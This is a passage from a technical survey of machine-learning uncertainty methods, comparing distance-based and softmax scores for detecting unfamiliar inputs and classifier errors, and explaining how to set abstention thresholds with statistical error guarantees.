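Postels and colleagues tested whether a stronger distance-preserving constraint improves uncertainty estimates, as it should, at least up to a point, if preserving distance is what makes these methods work. They varied the constraint's strength in classifiers of handwritten digits, then tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. They found no clear improvement with strength for DUQ, SNGP or DDU. Only a method that trains the network to reconstruct the input from its features, without fixing any particular distance, clearly improved. The researchers suspect that using pixel distances is the problem.

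*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) compared DUE and a density-based method called NatPN when trained with no constraint, with residual connections, and with the full bi-Lipschitz constraint, averaging results over five runs. The full constraint could improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but brought no significant improvement on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a collection of tissue images. Residual connections accounted for most of the reduction in collapse, consistent with a remark by Mukhoti and colleagues that these connections already make a network sensitive to its input.

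The constraint also made classifiers less accurate on shifted data, including digits with added colour. A network that must preserve differences in colour may come to rely on them, even though colour doesn't determine which digit an image shows. A distance constraint favours detecting a change over the competing goal of ignoring it.

Better training data helped more reliably. When Charpentier and colleagues pretrained DUE's network on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, and the average OOD detection score rose from 81.7 to 90.2 out of 100. Separate learning rates for the network and its uncertainty layer also helped. These results partly answer the criticisms by Postels and colleagues, since they suggest that the methods sometimes perform poorly because of how people train them.

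A more fundamental objection is that limiting how far a network can stretch distances makes collapse worse. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, base this on a standard theorem. If the coordinates of $x$ are independent and normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, and a function $f$ stretches distances by at most $\tau$, then

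$$P\bigl(\lvert f(x) - \mathbb{E} f(x) \rvert > s\bigr) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{s^2}{2\tau^2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A small $\tau$ forces the outputs close together. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau = 0.2$, the chance that the output is more than 1 unit from its average is at most 0.0000075. With $\tau = 1$, the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no information.

The theorem does not show that bi-Lipschitz networks collapse, because it concerns a function with a single output and uses only the upper bound on stretching. A network that multiplied every distance by 0.2 would bring its outputs closer together, but dissimilar inputs would remain just as far apart relative to similar ones, and the Mahalanobis distances would not change. In a residual network, a smaller $c$ also raises the lower bound, from 0.001 to 0.729 in the three-block example. The objection still applies to methods that control only the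 upper bound.

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called DDAR that doesn't constrain the network's weights. It compares the feature vector $z$ with a set of learned prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_m$ and replaces it with

$$\tilde h(x) = \exp\bigl(-[\cos(z, p_1), \dots, \cos(z, p_m)]\bigr)$$

DDAR then applies DUQ's class scores to $\tilde h(x)$. Extra loss terms are meant to keep the prototypes apart and to stop the network from relying on just one. DDAR works with any architecture, and Zhang and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier single-network methods on several benchmarks. But they prove only an upper bound for it, and the cosines don't depend on the length of $z$, so feature vectors of (1, 0) and (10, 0) would become identical. DDAR therefore gives no general guarantee against collapse either.

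### Using an earlier layer

All these methods require training a network in a particular way, which is no help to someone who already has a trained classifier. Jimenez and Katzfuss avoid retraining by taking features from an earlier layer, before collapse sets in. For each layer, they compare the variance within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the total variance, $\Sigma_T$:

$$\text{collapse ratio} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T)}$$

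A probabilistic skip connection uses the output of a layer that has not collapsed. To test for collapse, the method divides the sum of the variances within classes by the total variance. If the sum is 1 and the total is 10, the ratio is 0.1. A layer counts as collapsed when its ratio is below 0.2. Among the remaining layers, the method selects the one where assigning each example to the nearest class mean gives the highest accuracy. It then compresses that layer's output and fits a density model and a new classifier to it.

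In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization delayed collapse until the final layer. Without it, the network collapsed earlier, but some intermediate layers had both a ratio above 0.2 and high accuracy. The test was then repeated with ambiguous digits and clothing. For VGG-16, the skip connection raised the AUROC for detecting clothing from 0.93 to 1.00. A ResNet-18 with an ordinary final layer already reached 0.99, which left little room for improvement, and it scored the same with spectral normalization and with the skip connection.

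Skip connections also reduced the expected calibration error of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 0.023 to 0.005, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. Spectral normalization reduced the calibration error only to 0.022. Some of the improvement may come from the new classifier, which uses a Laplace approximation, rather than from the choice of layer. The collapse ratio is also only an indirect check, because it is computed from familiar classes. A layer can preserve variation among images of trucks and still give an image of a dog the same features as one of the trucks.

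If collapse is harmful, training that deliberately pulls each class's features closer together should make detection worse. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested this with center loss, an extra training term that pulls each feature vector towards its class mean. The detector combined Mahalanobis distance, similarity to the class means and softmax entropy. With center loss, a CIFAR-10 classifier was slightly more accurate (93.4% against 93.1%), but the detector's average AUROC on three kinds of unfamiliar image was lower (0.937 against 0.948).

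The evidence for this effect is weak. Each figure comes from a single run, and the average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0085 across five runs with center loss, not much smaller than the difference of 0.0117. The detector had also trained on some house-number images and random noise, two of the three kinds of unfamiliar image in the test. The comparison is more reliable on the third kind, CIFAR-100 images from classes unrelated to CIFAR-10, where the AUROC was 0.896 with center loss and 0.908 without it. For these images, the standard deviation across runs was only 0.004.

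## Tests against softmax confidence, and what distance misses

A distance score is worth the extra work only if it does something better than softmax confidence, and that depends on the task. Distance works best for detecting inputs from a different distribution, and much less well for catching the classifier's own errors.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

*OpenOOD v1.5* compares about 40 methods on the same classifiers and images. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and the far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The benchmark excludes more than 1,000 Tiny-ImageNet images that overlap with the known classes. The table gives AUROCs for softmax confidence and three distance scores. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

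| Training data | OOD data | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | k-th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.898 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.803 | 0.587 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.778 | 0.694 | 0.829 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.826 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.901 | 0.747 | 0.881 | 0.932 |
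| ImageNet | Near | 0.760 | 0.554 | 0.770 | 0.711 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.852 | 0.743 | 0.864 | 0.902 |

On far-OOD images, the neighbour score beat softmax confidence every time, by 2 to 5 percentage points. On near-OOD images, it was clearly ahead only for CIFAR-10, and for ImageNet it was 5 points behind. The original Mahalanobis score did worse than softmax confidence in all eight rows, while the relative version did better in five, mostly by small margins.

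"Near" and "far" don't mean quite the same thing in every row. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to say which other images resemble them, so the benchmark sorts ImageNet's OOD sets into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them. For ImageNet, "near" therefore partly means "hard for the detectors of the time".

Some of the strongest competitors to distance scores are simple, but no method did best on every benchmark. Temperature scaling, which can change how inputs rank when there are more than two classes, raised softmax confidence's scores on ImageNet to 0.771 (near) and 0.876 (far), slightly above relative Mahalanobis. The best post-hoc method on ImageNet was ASH, which sets most of the activations in a late layer to zero before the network computes its logits. It scored 0.782 and 0.957 there, but only 0.753 and 0.785 on CIFAR-10, far below plain softmax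 confidence.

The ranking also changes with the network. *OpenOOD v1.5* found that the relative Mahalanobis score works much better on vision transformers than on ResNets, while ASH does much worse on transformers. In a newer comparison of pretrained image models, Janiak and colleagues found that the relative score beat the original Mahalanobis score in most settings. The improvement was largest for models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, and with the relative score, some of these matched or exceeded their fine-tuned counterparts.

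All of these tests measure only how well a detector flags new classes. In a harder version, the detector must also accept known classes in an unfamiliar form, such as blurred photographs, drawings and newly collected pictures. Most methods' near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet then fell by more than 10 points, and softmax confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608. The benchmark counts flagging a blurry dog as a mistake, because a person would not call it a new kind of thing. But the classifier labelled only 54% of this wider set of known-class images correctly, so many of the flags counted as mistakes may have been useful warnings.

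### Catching the classifier's own errors

Jaeger and colleagues compared how well scores from several research traditions detect a network's wrong answers, whatever their cause. They used six image datasets, including wildlife photographs from automatic cameras and tissue samples from different hospitals. Some test images came from the training distribution. Others showed new subtypes of known classes, had been corrupted by noise or blur, or belonged to classes absent from the training data.

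Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage. If one ranks $N$ predictions from most to least confident, and $e_i$ is 1 when the $i$-th is wrong and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

A lower AURC is better. Suppose classifier A makes four predictions and only the third most confident is wrong. The selective risks are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is 0.146. Classifier B gets its two least confident predictions wrong, which gives risks of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2 and an AURC of 0.208. B ranks its predictions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1 against A's 0.67, but A is the better system because it makes fewer mistakes. This matters for methods such as DUQ and SNGP, which change the classifier as well as the score, because a method could improve its AUROC by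 making additional errors that are easy to spot.

A simple softmax baseline did best overall. Mahalanobis distance and other scores designed for OOD detection did better mainly when the new images came from an entirely different dataset. Softmax scores generally did better on corrupted images and new subtypes. One likely reason, as with DDU on the simulated driving scenes, is that distance scores do not use the predicted label.

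Results on medical images were similar. Bernhardt et al. (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, found that no score they tested consistently beat softmax confidence at detecting errors, and that better OOD detection did not necessarily mean better error detection. A literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) comes to much the same conclusion about more elaborate scores.

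*ShiftGuard* (2026) tested whether adding distance to confidence improves error detection. Its ten-class image classifier had an average confidence of 98.1% on 1,000 held-out images but an accuracy of 92.4%. Feature distance contained some information about which answers were wrong, but it ranked them less well than confidence did, and combining it with confidence and entropy detected errors less well than confidence alone. The most common errors may explain why. The classifier labelled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs, and a cat that the network mistakes for a dog may well have features close to those of the training dogs. This was a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

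*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) provides the best counter-evidence. At any point in feature space, softmax confidence changes fastest in one direction, and a small step at right angles to that direction leaves confidence almost unchanged. With 512 features, something could be wrong in any of 511 directions with little effect on confidence. The paper's method, CANARY, therefore checks whether the part of the feature vector that has little effect on confidence is typical of the predicted class. It doesn't assume that this part has a Gaussian distribution, because the distribution varied a great deal between networks.

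Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five networks under many kinds of shift. It matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of 385 cases, although they had chosen every setting using in-distribution data alone. They compared the methods by excess AURC, which is AURC minus the lowest value possible for a classifier with the same accuracy. (For classifier A above, the lowest is 0.0625, so the excess is 0.083.) Because the count includes ties, it mainly shows that CANARY rarely did worse than softmax confidence, not how much it helped. The gains were largest where softmax confidence was weakest, including on natural shifts such as drawings of familiar objects and photographs from unusual angles.

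These results can both be right, because *ShiftGuard* used an ordinary feature distance, whereas CANARY is designed to find information that confidence lacks and compares the input with the class the network predicted. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, also compare the processing in several layers with the typical pattern for the predicted class. In tests on two networks, their method outperformed existing methods at detecting both errors and OOD inputs, though they still describe softmax confidence as a strong baseline for detecting errors.

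### When unusual inputs have ordinary features

Li and colleagues make the more basic criticism that no adjustment to the distance formula will fix feature-based OOD detection. They argue that the formula measures whether an input's features are unusual, but an input from a different distribution can have ordinary features.

A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 reached 95% accuracy. But when Mahalanobis distance was used to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Cats were the only animals in the training data, so the network could recognise them without learning how to tell cats from dogs.

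Because such a small network might be an easy target, Li and colleagues also examined two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. To find out how well a feature-based detector could possibly do, they trained a linear classifier for each OOD dataset to tell the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones, then tested it on features it had not seen. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from examples of the unfamiliar images it must detect, which a real detector does not have.

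Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder datasets. The hardest was ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the usual 1,000. Li and colleagues treat the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC as error that no feature-based score can avoid. This error fell only slowly as models grew, and was still over 5 percentage points with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large model pretrained on images from the internet.

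"Irreducible" is somewhat too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. If familiar features formed a ball and unfamiliar ones a shell around it, the oracle would do no better than chance, but distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. Li and colleagues themselves describe the oracle as a proxy for the best possible detector. The experiment is good evidence that the features overlap, but it doesn't prove exactly how much of the error is unavoidable. The dogs and cats are a clearer case, since no formula can separate two inputs with identical features. For the same reason, as *OpenOOD v1.5* warns, inputs built to look familiar in feature space can defeat these scores.

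### Finding the directions that matter

Sometimes the features contain the information needed to detect an unfamiliar input, but irrelevant differences obscure it in the distance score, as in Ren and colleagues' simulation. To measure how much this matters in real networks, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC.

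This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. The score had therefore been doing badly mostly because it gave weight to the wrong directions.

An engineer could not use this in practice, because choosing the directions relied on the OOD images. The best directions also differed between datasets. For one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the score significantly worse at detecting images from Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis score is designed to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data, but on ImageNet-OOD it gave the transformers little or no improvement over the original Mahalanobis score.

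Modeling the familiar features more accurately doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance in the Mahalanobis score with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. As the model's fit to familiar ImageNet features got worse, its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

They explain this with Bayes' rule. For a fixed share of OOD inputs, the odds that an input $x$ is OOD are proportional to

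$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

where ID stands for in-distribution. A density model of the training data supplies only the bottom half of this ratio. Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers distributed normally around 0, and OOD inputs are distributed normally around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs finds −2 and 2 equally unusual, though −2 is almost certainly familiar. Ranking inputs by the model's density gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Simply treating larger numbers as more suspicious gives 0.92, but only someone who knew that the OOD inputs lay to the right would think of doing so.

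What counts as unfamiliar also depends on the purpose. In another of their examples, the familiar images show 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model of how common each breed is would typically treat a dog as 100 times more suspicious than a cat, because dogs are split among 100 times as many breeds. Someone who only wants to detect other animals and objects would do better to model how common dogs and cats are overall.

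### Doubt about the label is not novelty

Li and colleagues are just as critical of softmax confidence. It measures uncertainty about which known label to choose, not about whether the input belongs to any known class.

Familiar inputs can therefore look unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of its classes, and a classifier is unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the logit-based scores had an AUROC of around 0.6. Networks can also be confident on unfamiliar inputs. On the "striped" category of a texture dataset, they were about as confident as on ordinary images, so the scores performed at roughly chance level. Across 14 image models and three OOD datasets, softmax confidence accepted 66.5% of OOD images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

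Since distance and confidence have different weaknesses, adding them together might seem promising. Li and colleagues tried this with a normalised sum of the Mahalanobis score and softmax confidence. It helped some models detect textures but brought no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If a dog has the features of a cat, both scores are computed from the same misleading features. (The SDM activation, covered later, combines distance with the class scores in a different way.)

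They also tested several other proposed remedies:

- Bayesian uncertainty about the last layer's weights became less useful for detection as the network saw more familiar data. More data settle the weights, but they don't make unfamiliar inputs disappear. This objection applies less to distance, since a million more digits would hardly bring a shoe any closer.
- An extra "none of these" class worked only for objects like its training examples. A network trained to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, could recognise bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
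- Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images, improved the detection of most new classes. But it reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on shifted images of known classes by over 10%.

Pretraining on a wide range of images helped more, because it leads a network to learn more kinds of features. The underlying problem remained, even in the largest models.

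### Does the origin of an input matter?

However, users of a classifier may not care where an input came from, only whether the answer is right. Jaeger and colleagues judge scores by that standard, and some of Li and colleagues' evidence looks different when judged the same way.

When a photograph contains several objects but only one label counts as correct, the classifier has a real chance of being wrong, so low confidence is a reasonable warning. Another test used a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual threshold, softmax confidence accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. This was counted as a failure because the model had trained on other kinds of text. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model could have answered many of those pairs correctly, and a system that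 flagged them all would have been less useful.

Li and colleagues would accept part of this reply. They argue that people often want a model to handle images from a new hospital, not just detect that the hospital is new. It is also awkward to use a network's features to detect a change that engineers designed the network to ignore.

Their main conclusion still holds, though. A dog labelled as a cat is an error as well as an OOD input, and neither distance nor confidence can reveal it if the dog's features match those of real cats. The same is true of a striped texture that receives a confident label, since every available label is wrong. The finding about irrelevant directions also holds in a weaker form. Even someone interested only in errors must decide which differences in the features matter, and familiar data alone may not be enough to decide that.

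For some jobs, whether an input comes from the training distribution also matters in itself. A pathologist may want to see every slide that shows a rare disease, even if the classifier's answer is acceptable. An engineer may want to know that a camera has started producing a new kind of image before anyone has labels to measure the error rate.

### Brain signals and tissue slides

Most of these benchmarks use photographs of everyday objects. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that detectors that do well on these varied images do worse when all the training data come from one narrow domain, such as medical scans or factory inspection images. Two studies from 2026 show that results can be unpredictable.

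Mulder and colleagues ran their brain-signal tests on three sets of recordings, each with four classes of movement or rest, and left out each class in turn. The table gives median AUROCs.

| Recordings | Softmax confidence | k-th neighbour | DUQ | DDU | MC Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNCI2014 (9 people) | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.509 | 0.519 | 0.597 |
| Schirrmeister2017 (12 people) | 0.545 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.737 |
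| Stieger2021 (62 people) | 0.665 | 0.632 | 0.472 | 0.489 | 0.679 |

None of the three feature-based scores beat softmax confidence on any set of recordings, and several were at or below chance. In the largest set, softmax confidence detected the missing class better for people whose known movements the classifier could tell apart more easily (rank correlation 0.77). DDU's density score had no such relationship with how well the classifier did.

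The comparison is slightly unfair to DUQ and DDU. Mulder and colleagues trained DUQ's class centroids on top of a fixed network instead of training the two together, and they applied spectral normalization to only one layer. However, someone adding these methods to an existing brain-computer interface might well do the same.

Distance did much better on tissue slides. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that distinguishes the two most common types of lung cancer, using slides of other cancers as OOD inputs. A pretrained pathology model supplied the classifier's inputs, either as one list of numbers for the whole slide or as separate lists for many small patches, which another network combined. The table gives AUROCs for both versions. The two pancreatic rows come from different slide collections.

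| OOD slides | Whole slide: softmax | Whole slide: Mahalanobis | Patches: softmax | Patches: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain cancer | 0.775 | 0.949 | 0.697 | 0.738 |
| Colon cancer | 0.779 | 0.949 | 0.690 | 0.841 |
| Breast cancer | 0.781 | 0.936 | 0.612 | 0.713 |
| Pancreatic cancer (CPTAC) | 0.809 | 0.911 | 0.644 | 0.618 |
| Pancreatic cancer (TCGA) | 0.807 | 0.953 | 0.485 | 0.838 |

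With whole-slide features, the Mahalanobis score was 10 to 17 points ahead of softmax confidence. The neighbour score, which did so well on far-OOD photographs, reached at most about 0.81 on these five sets. With patch features, the Mahalanobis score's lead varied widely, and it scored below softmax confidence on one of the pancreatic sets. It also scored below softmax confidence on slides prepared with a different stain (0.549 against 0.693), although the difference in stain is obvious to the eye.

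In a harder and more realistic test on other lung conditions, the whole-slide Mahalanobis score fell to 0.723 for non-cancerous changes such as calcification, 0.744 for harmless conditions that resemble cancer, and 0.797 for rare lung cancers. A hospital that relied on the brain or colon cancer results would have expected much better detection than this.

Kahya and colleagues' method, ZIO, reached 0.976, 0.973 and 0.870 on these three tests. Like the Mahalanobis score, it measures closeness to known classes. For each class, it averages the features of one example slide with those of a written description, then scores a new slide by its similarity to the nearest average. But ZIO uses the pretrained model's features directly, while the Mahalanobis score used a network further trained to distinguish only two lung cancers. The written descriptions account for some of ZIO's advantage. Some of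 the rest may come from avoiding that further training, which did little to preserve the features that distinguish lung cancer from inflamed or scarred lung tissue.

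## Turning a score into a decision to abstain

A hospital that ranks slides by confidence or distance still has to choose a threshold, which determines how many the classifier labels. A looser threshold raises coverage, the fraction of slides labeled, and usually also selective risk, the error rate on the labeled slides. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

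### Choosing a point on the curve

The test results in *ShiftGuard* give a rough curve for a CIFAR-10 classifier that got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong. Images in the table are accepted in order of softmax entropy, lowest first. The last column gives the error rate among the images added since the row above.

| Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Error rate of added images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
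| 70% | 43 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 281 | 3.1% | 18.3% |
| 100% | 708 | 7.1% | 42.7% |

An engineer who knows how bad an abstention is relative to an error can use the last column to choose the coverage. Suppose one error is as bad as ten referrals to a person. Going from 70% to 80% coverage saves 1,000 referrals, which is equivalent to avoiding 100 errors, and adds only 55 errors. Going from 80% to 90% also saves 1,000 referrals but adds 183 errors, so coverage should stay near 80%. This is Chow's rule with measured error rates in place of probabilities.

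If the application has a target error rate, the threshold can be set using the selective risk, which is the error rate on the inputs the model answers. A limit of 3.2% lets the model answer 90% of inputs, even though almost a fifth of the last thousand answers added to reach that coverage are wrong. If people can check only 1,000 of every 10,000 images, the model has to answer the other 9,000 whatever its error rate. Setting the threshold this way requires no labels, but if unfamiliar inputs become more common, a fixed threshold will send people more cases than they can handle.

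### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold that meets the error limit on a few hundred labelled examples may not meet it on new data. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated the common practice of picking the most permissive threshold whose observed error rate is within the limit. With 200 calibration examples and a 5% limit, the error rate on new data exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

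Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use a binomial bound instead. If the system accepts $n$ calibration examples and gets $e$ of them wrong, the upper bound $b$ on its selective risk solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound is too low. With no errors, the equation becomes $(1-b)^n = \delta$. For 300 accepted examples and $\delta = 0.05$, $b = 1 - 0.05^{1/300}$, or about 1%. If the true error rate were 1%, 300 examples would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. A single error raises the bound to about 1.6%.

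The calculation assumes that the engineer fixed the threshold before looking at the calibration labels. Someone who tries many thresholds is likely to find one that looks better than it is. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 300 thresholds, the bound for 300 error-free examples rises from 1% to 2.9%. Bringing it back to 1% would take 866 error-free examples.

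Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search, which needs a smaller correction. They sort the $m$ labelled examples by confidence, place the threshold at the middle one and compute the bound. If the bound is below the target, they lower the threshold to accept more examples; otherwise they raise it. The search takes about $\log_2 m$ steps, so they divide $\delta$ by that number instead of by $m$. With 300 examples, the search takes nine steps, and the bound would be 1.7% if all 300 were error-free. Their proof treats each threshold as independent of the labels, but every threshold after the first depends on errors already counted, so the correction may be somewhat too small.

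In experiments with softmax confidence and $\delta = 0.001$, the error rate on fresh images never exceeded the bound. A CIFAR-10 classifier could answer 79% of images with a guaranteed error rate of 1%. An ImageNet classifier could answer 49% at a 5% error rate and 26% at 2%.

Another approach starts with a strict threshold, tests progressively looser ones in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full $\delta$, because the procedure goes wrong only if it passes the first unsafe threshold on the list. The drawback is that one unlucky failure ends the search. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and calculates how much data such guarantees need. Suppose the error limit is 10% and the true error rate is 5%. An 80% chance of certifying one group of inputs then requires 179 accepted examples. Certifying 50 groups at once requires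 450 examples per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%.

### Does distance increase certified coverage?

Mitra Varun Gogulapati's *ShiftGuard* (November 2026) also tests whether a simple distance lets a system answer more inputs at a guaranteed error rate. Gogulapati trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept separate images for computing class centroids, fitting combined scores and calibration. The distance is the root-mean-square difference between an image's 512 standardised features and the centroid of its predicted class. A logistic regression combined this distance with softmax confidence and entropy.

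Gogulapati fixed 21 thresholds in advance for each of five scores and considered three calibration sizes, which made 315 rules. The bounds held for all the rules simultaneously with 95% confidence. The table shows each score's AUROC for detecting errors and the share of test images the network could answer using that score with a certified error rate of at most 5%.

| Score | AUROC | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
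|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | none | none | 62.0% |
| All three | 0.881 | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |

With 315 rules, certifying a 5% error rate requires at least 171 accepted images with no errors. A score calibrated on 250 images must therefore rank almost every error in the bottom third. Among the 5,000 test images that each score ranked as most reliable, entropy had 8 errors, the three-way combination had 34 and distance had 48.

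Searching for a threshold also loosens the bound. With 1,000 calibration images, the best entropy rule accepted 846, including 15 errors, and its bound was 4.0%. The bound would have been about 2.7% for a single threshold fixed in advance. The error rate on the test images was 2.05%.

Gogulapati concludes that the distance did not help enough to justify its added complexity. This is fair for one training run and one crude distance, which ignores correlations between features. The logistic regression also learned its weights from only 76 errors. Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* includes no shifted or unfamiliar images, so it tests the distance only on familiar ones, where it is least needed.

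### Why the guarantee weakens under shift

The binomial bound assumes that the calibration examples and later inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Conformal coverage needs only exchangeability, but that also fails when the input distribution changes. These guarantees are therefore weakest when inputs are unlike the calibration data, which is when people most want a distance score. Suppose a digit classifier made no errors on 300 accepted calibration digits, but 5% of the inputs it accepts in use are shoes. Its error rate is at least 5%, even though the bound is 1%. A distance score may reject many of the shoes, but we can't measure how many by calibrating on digits alone.

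Zhou and Wang measured the effect with simulated groups of inputs that differed in how common and how detectable errors were. When they mixed all the groups into both calibration and test data, the two tightest bounds failed in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on three others, the same bounds failed in 9% to 30% of trials. The guaranteed maximum was 10%.

A detector of AI-generated images showed a similar pattern. Whether it exceeded a 20% error budget depended on which image generators were missing from the calibration set. It exceeded the budget in every trial where the three hardest generators were all missing, and in no trial where at most one of them was. Choosing the strictest of several group thresholds prevented most failures in the simulation, but with a 10% budget it cut coverage from 62% to 2%.

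Under covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) explains that an engineer can then restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration example according to how common such inputs are in deployment relative to the calibration set. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights may require larger calibration samples. Weighting cannot restore the guarantee for shoes, because the calibration set contains no shoes to weight.

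*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends pairing abstention with safeguards such as shift detection. Distance can help detect shift even when it ranks errors poorly. If 1% of calibration inputs lie beyond some distance but 6% of this week's inputs do, the engineer has good reason to distrust the certificate before any new labels arrive.

### Prediction sets that can be empty

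Conformal prediction can make abstention one of the classifier's outputs. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, return a set of labels instead of a single label. They compare the input with held-out examples of each class $k$ to get a p-value $p_k(x)$, and keep the classes that the input plausibly fits:

$$C(x) = \{k : p_k(x) > \alpha\}$$

A clear handwritten 4 might produce the label set {4}, and a messy one might produce {4, 9}. A shoe that fits no class produces the empty set. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the set includes the correct label for at least 95% of inputs from each known class.

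The p-values could come from a plain Euclidean distance, as *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) notes. Guan and Tibshirani's method, BCOPS, uses a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs instead. For each class, it trains a second classifier to tell that class's training examples from the batch, which approximates the score

$$v_k(x) = \frac{f_k(x)}{f_k(x) + f_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

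where $f_k$ is the density of class $k$ and $f_{\text{test}}$ that of the batch. A shoe scores low for "4" because shoes appear in the batch but not among the training 4s.

In a simulation, two classes differed only on the first of ten features, and outliers differed from both classes on the second. BCOPS gave an empty set to 84% of the outliers, compared with 46% for sets based on each class's density and 20% for sets based only on comparing the known classes with each other. The last figure is low because the second feature does not help tell the known classes apart. The density sets also often listed both labels. They contained only the correct label for 57% of ordinary inputs, compared with 95% for BCOPS.

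The guarantee still holds if some classes become more or less common, but not if the examples within a class start to look different. It also doesn't cover what share of outliers will get an empty set. Guan and Tibshirani propose a way to estimate that share, which assumes that outliers do not occur where examples of a known class are densest. If the method uses a network's features, the dogs that Li, Lu and colleagues found among the cats would violate this assumption.

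### Two thresholds

An ambiguous input and an unfamiliar one call for different responses. A system can tell them apart, much as DDU does, with one threshold on softmax confidence and another on distance. Suppose a digit classifier answers only when its confidence is at least 0.8 and the distance p-value is at least 0.01. A scrawl with a confidence of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.4 fails only the confidence test, so the system reports it as ambiguous, and a person might ask the writer what it says. A shoe with a confidence of 0.97 and a p-value of 0.003 fails only the distance test, which suggests that the classifier needs different training data or is receiving the wrong kind of picture. When an input fails both tests, "unfamiliar" is the safer description. This is the old division between ambiguity reject and distance reject. (The high-reliability region of the SDM activation, covered later,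 also combines several conditions.)

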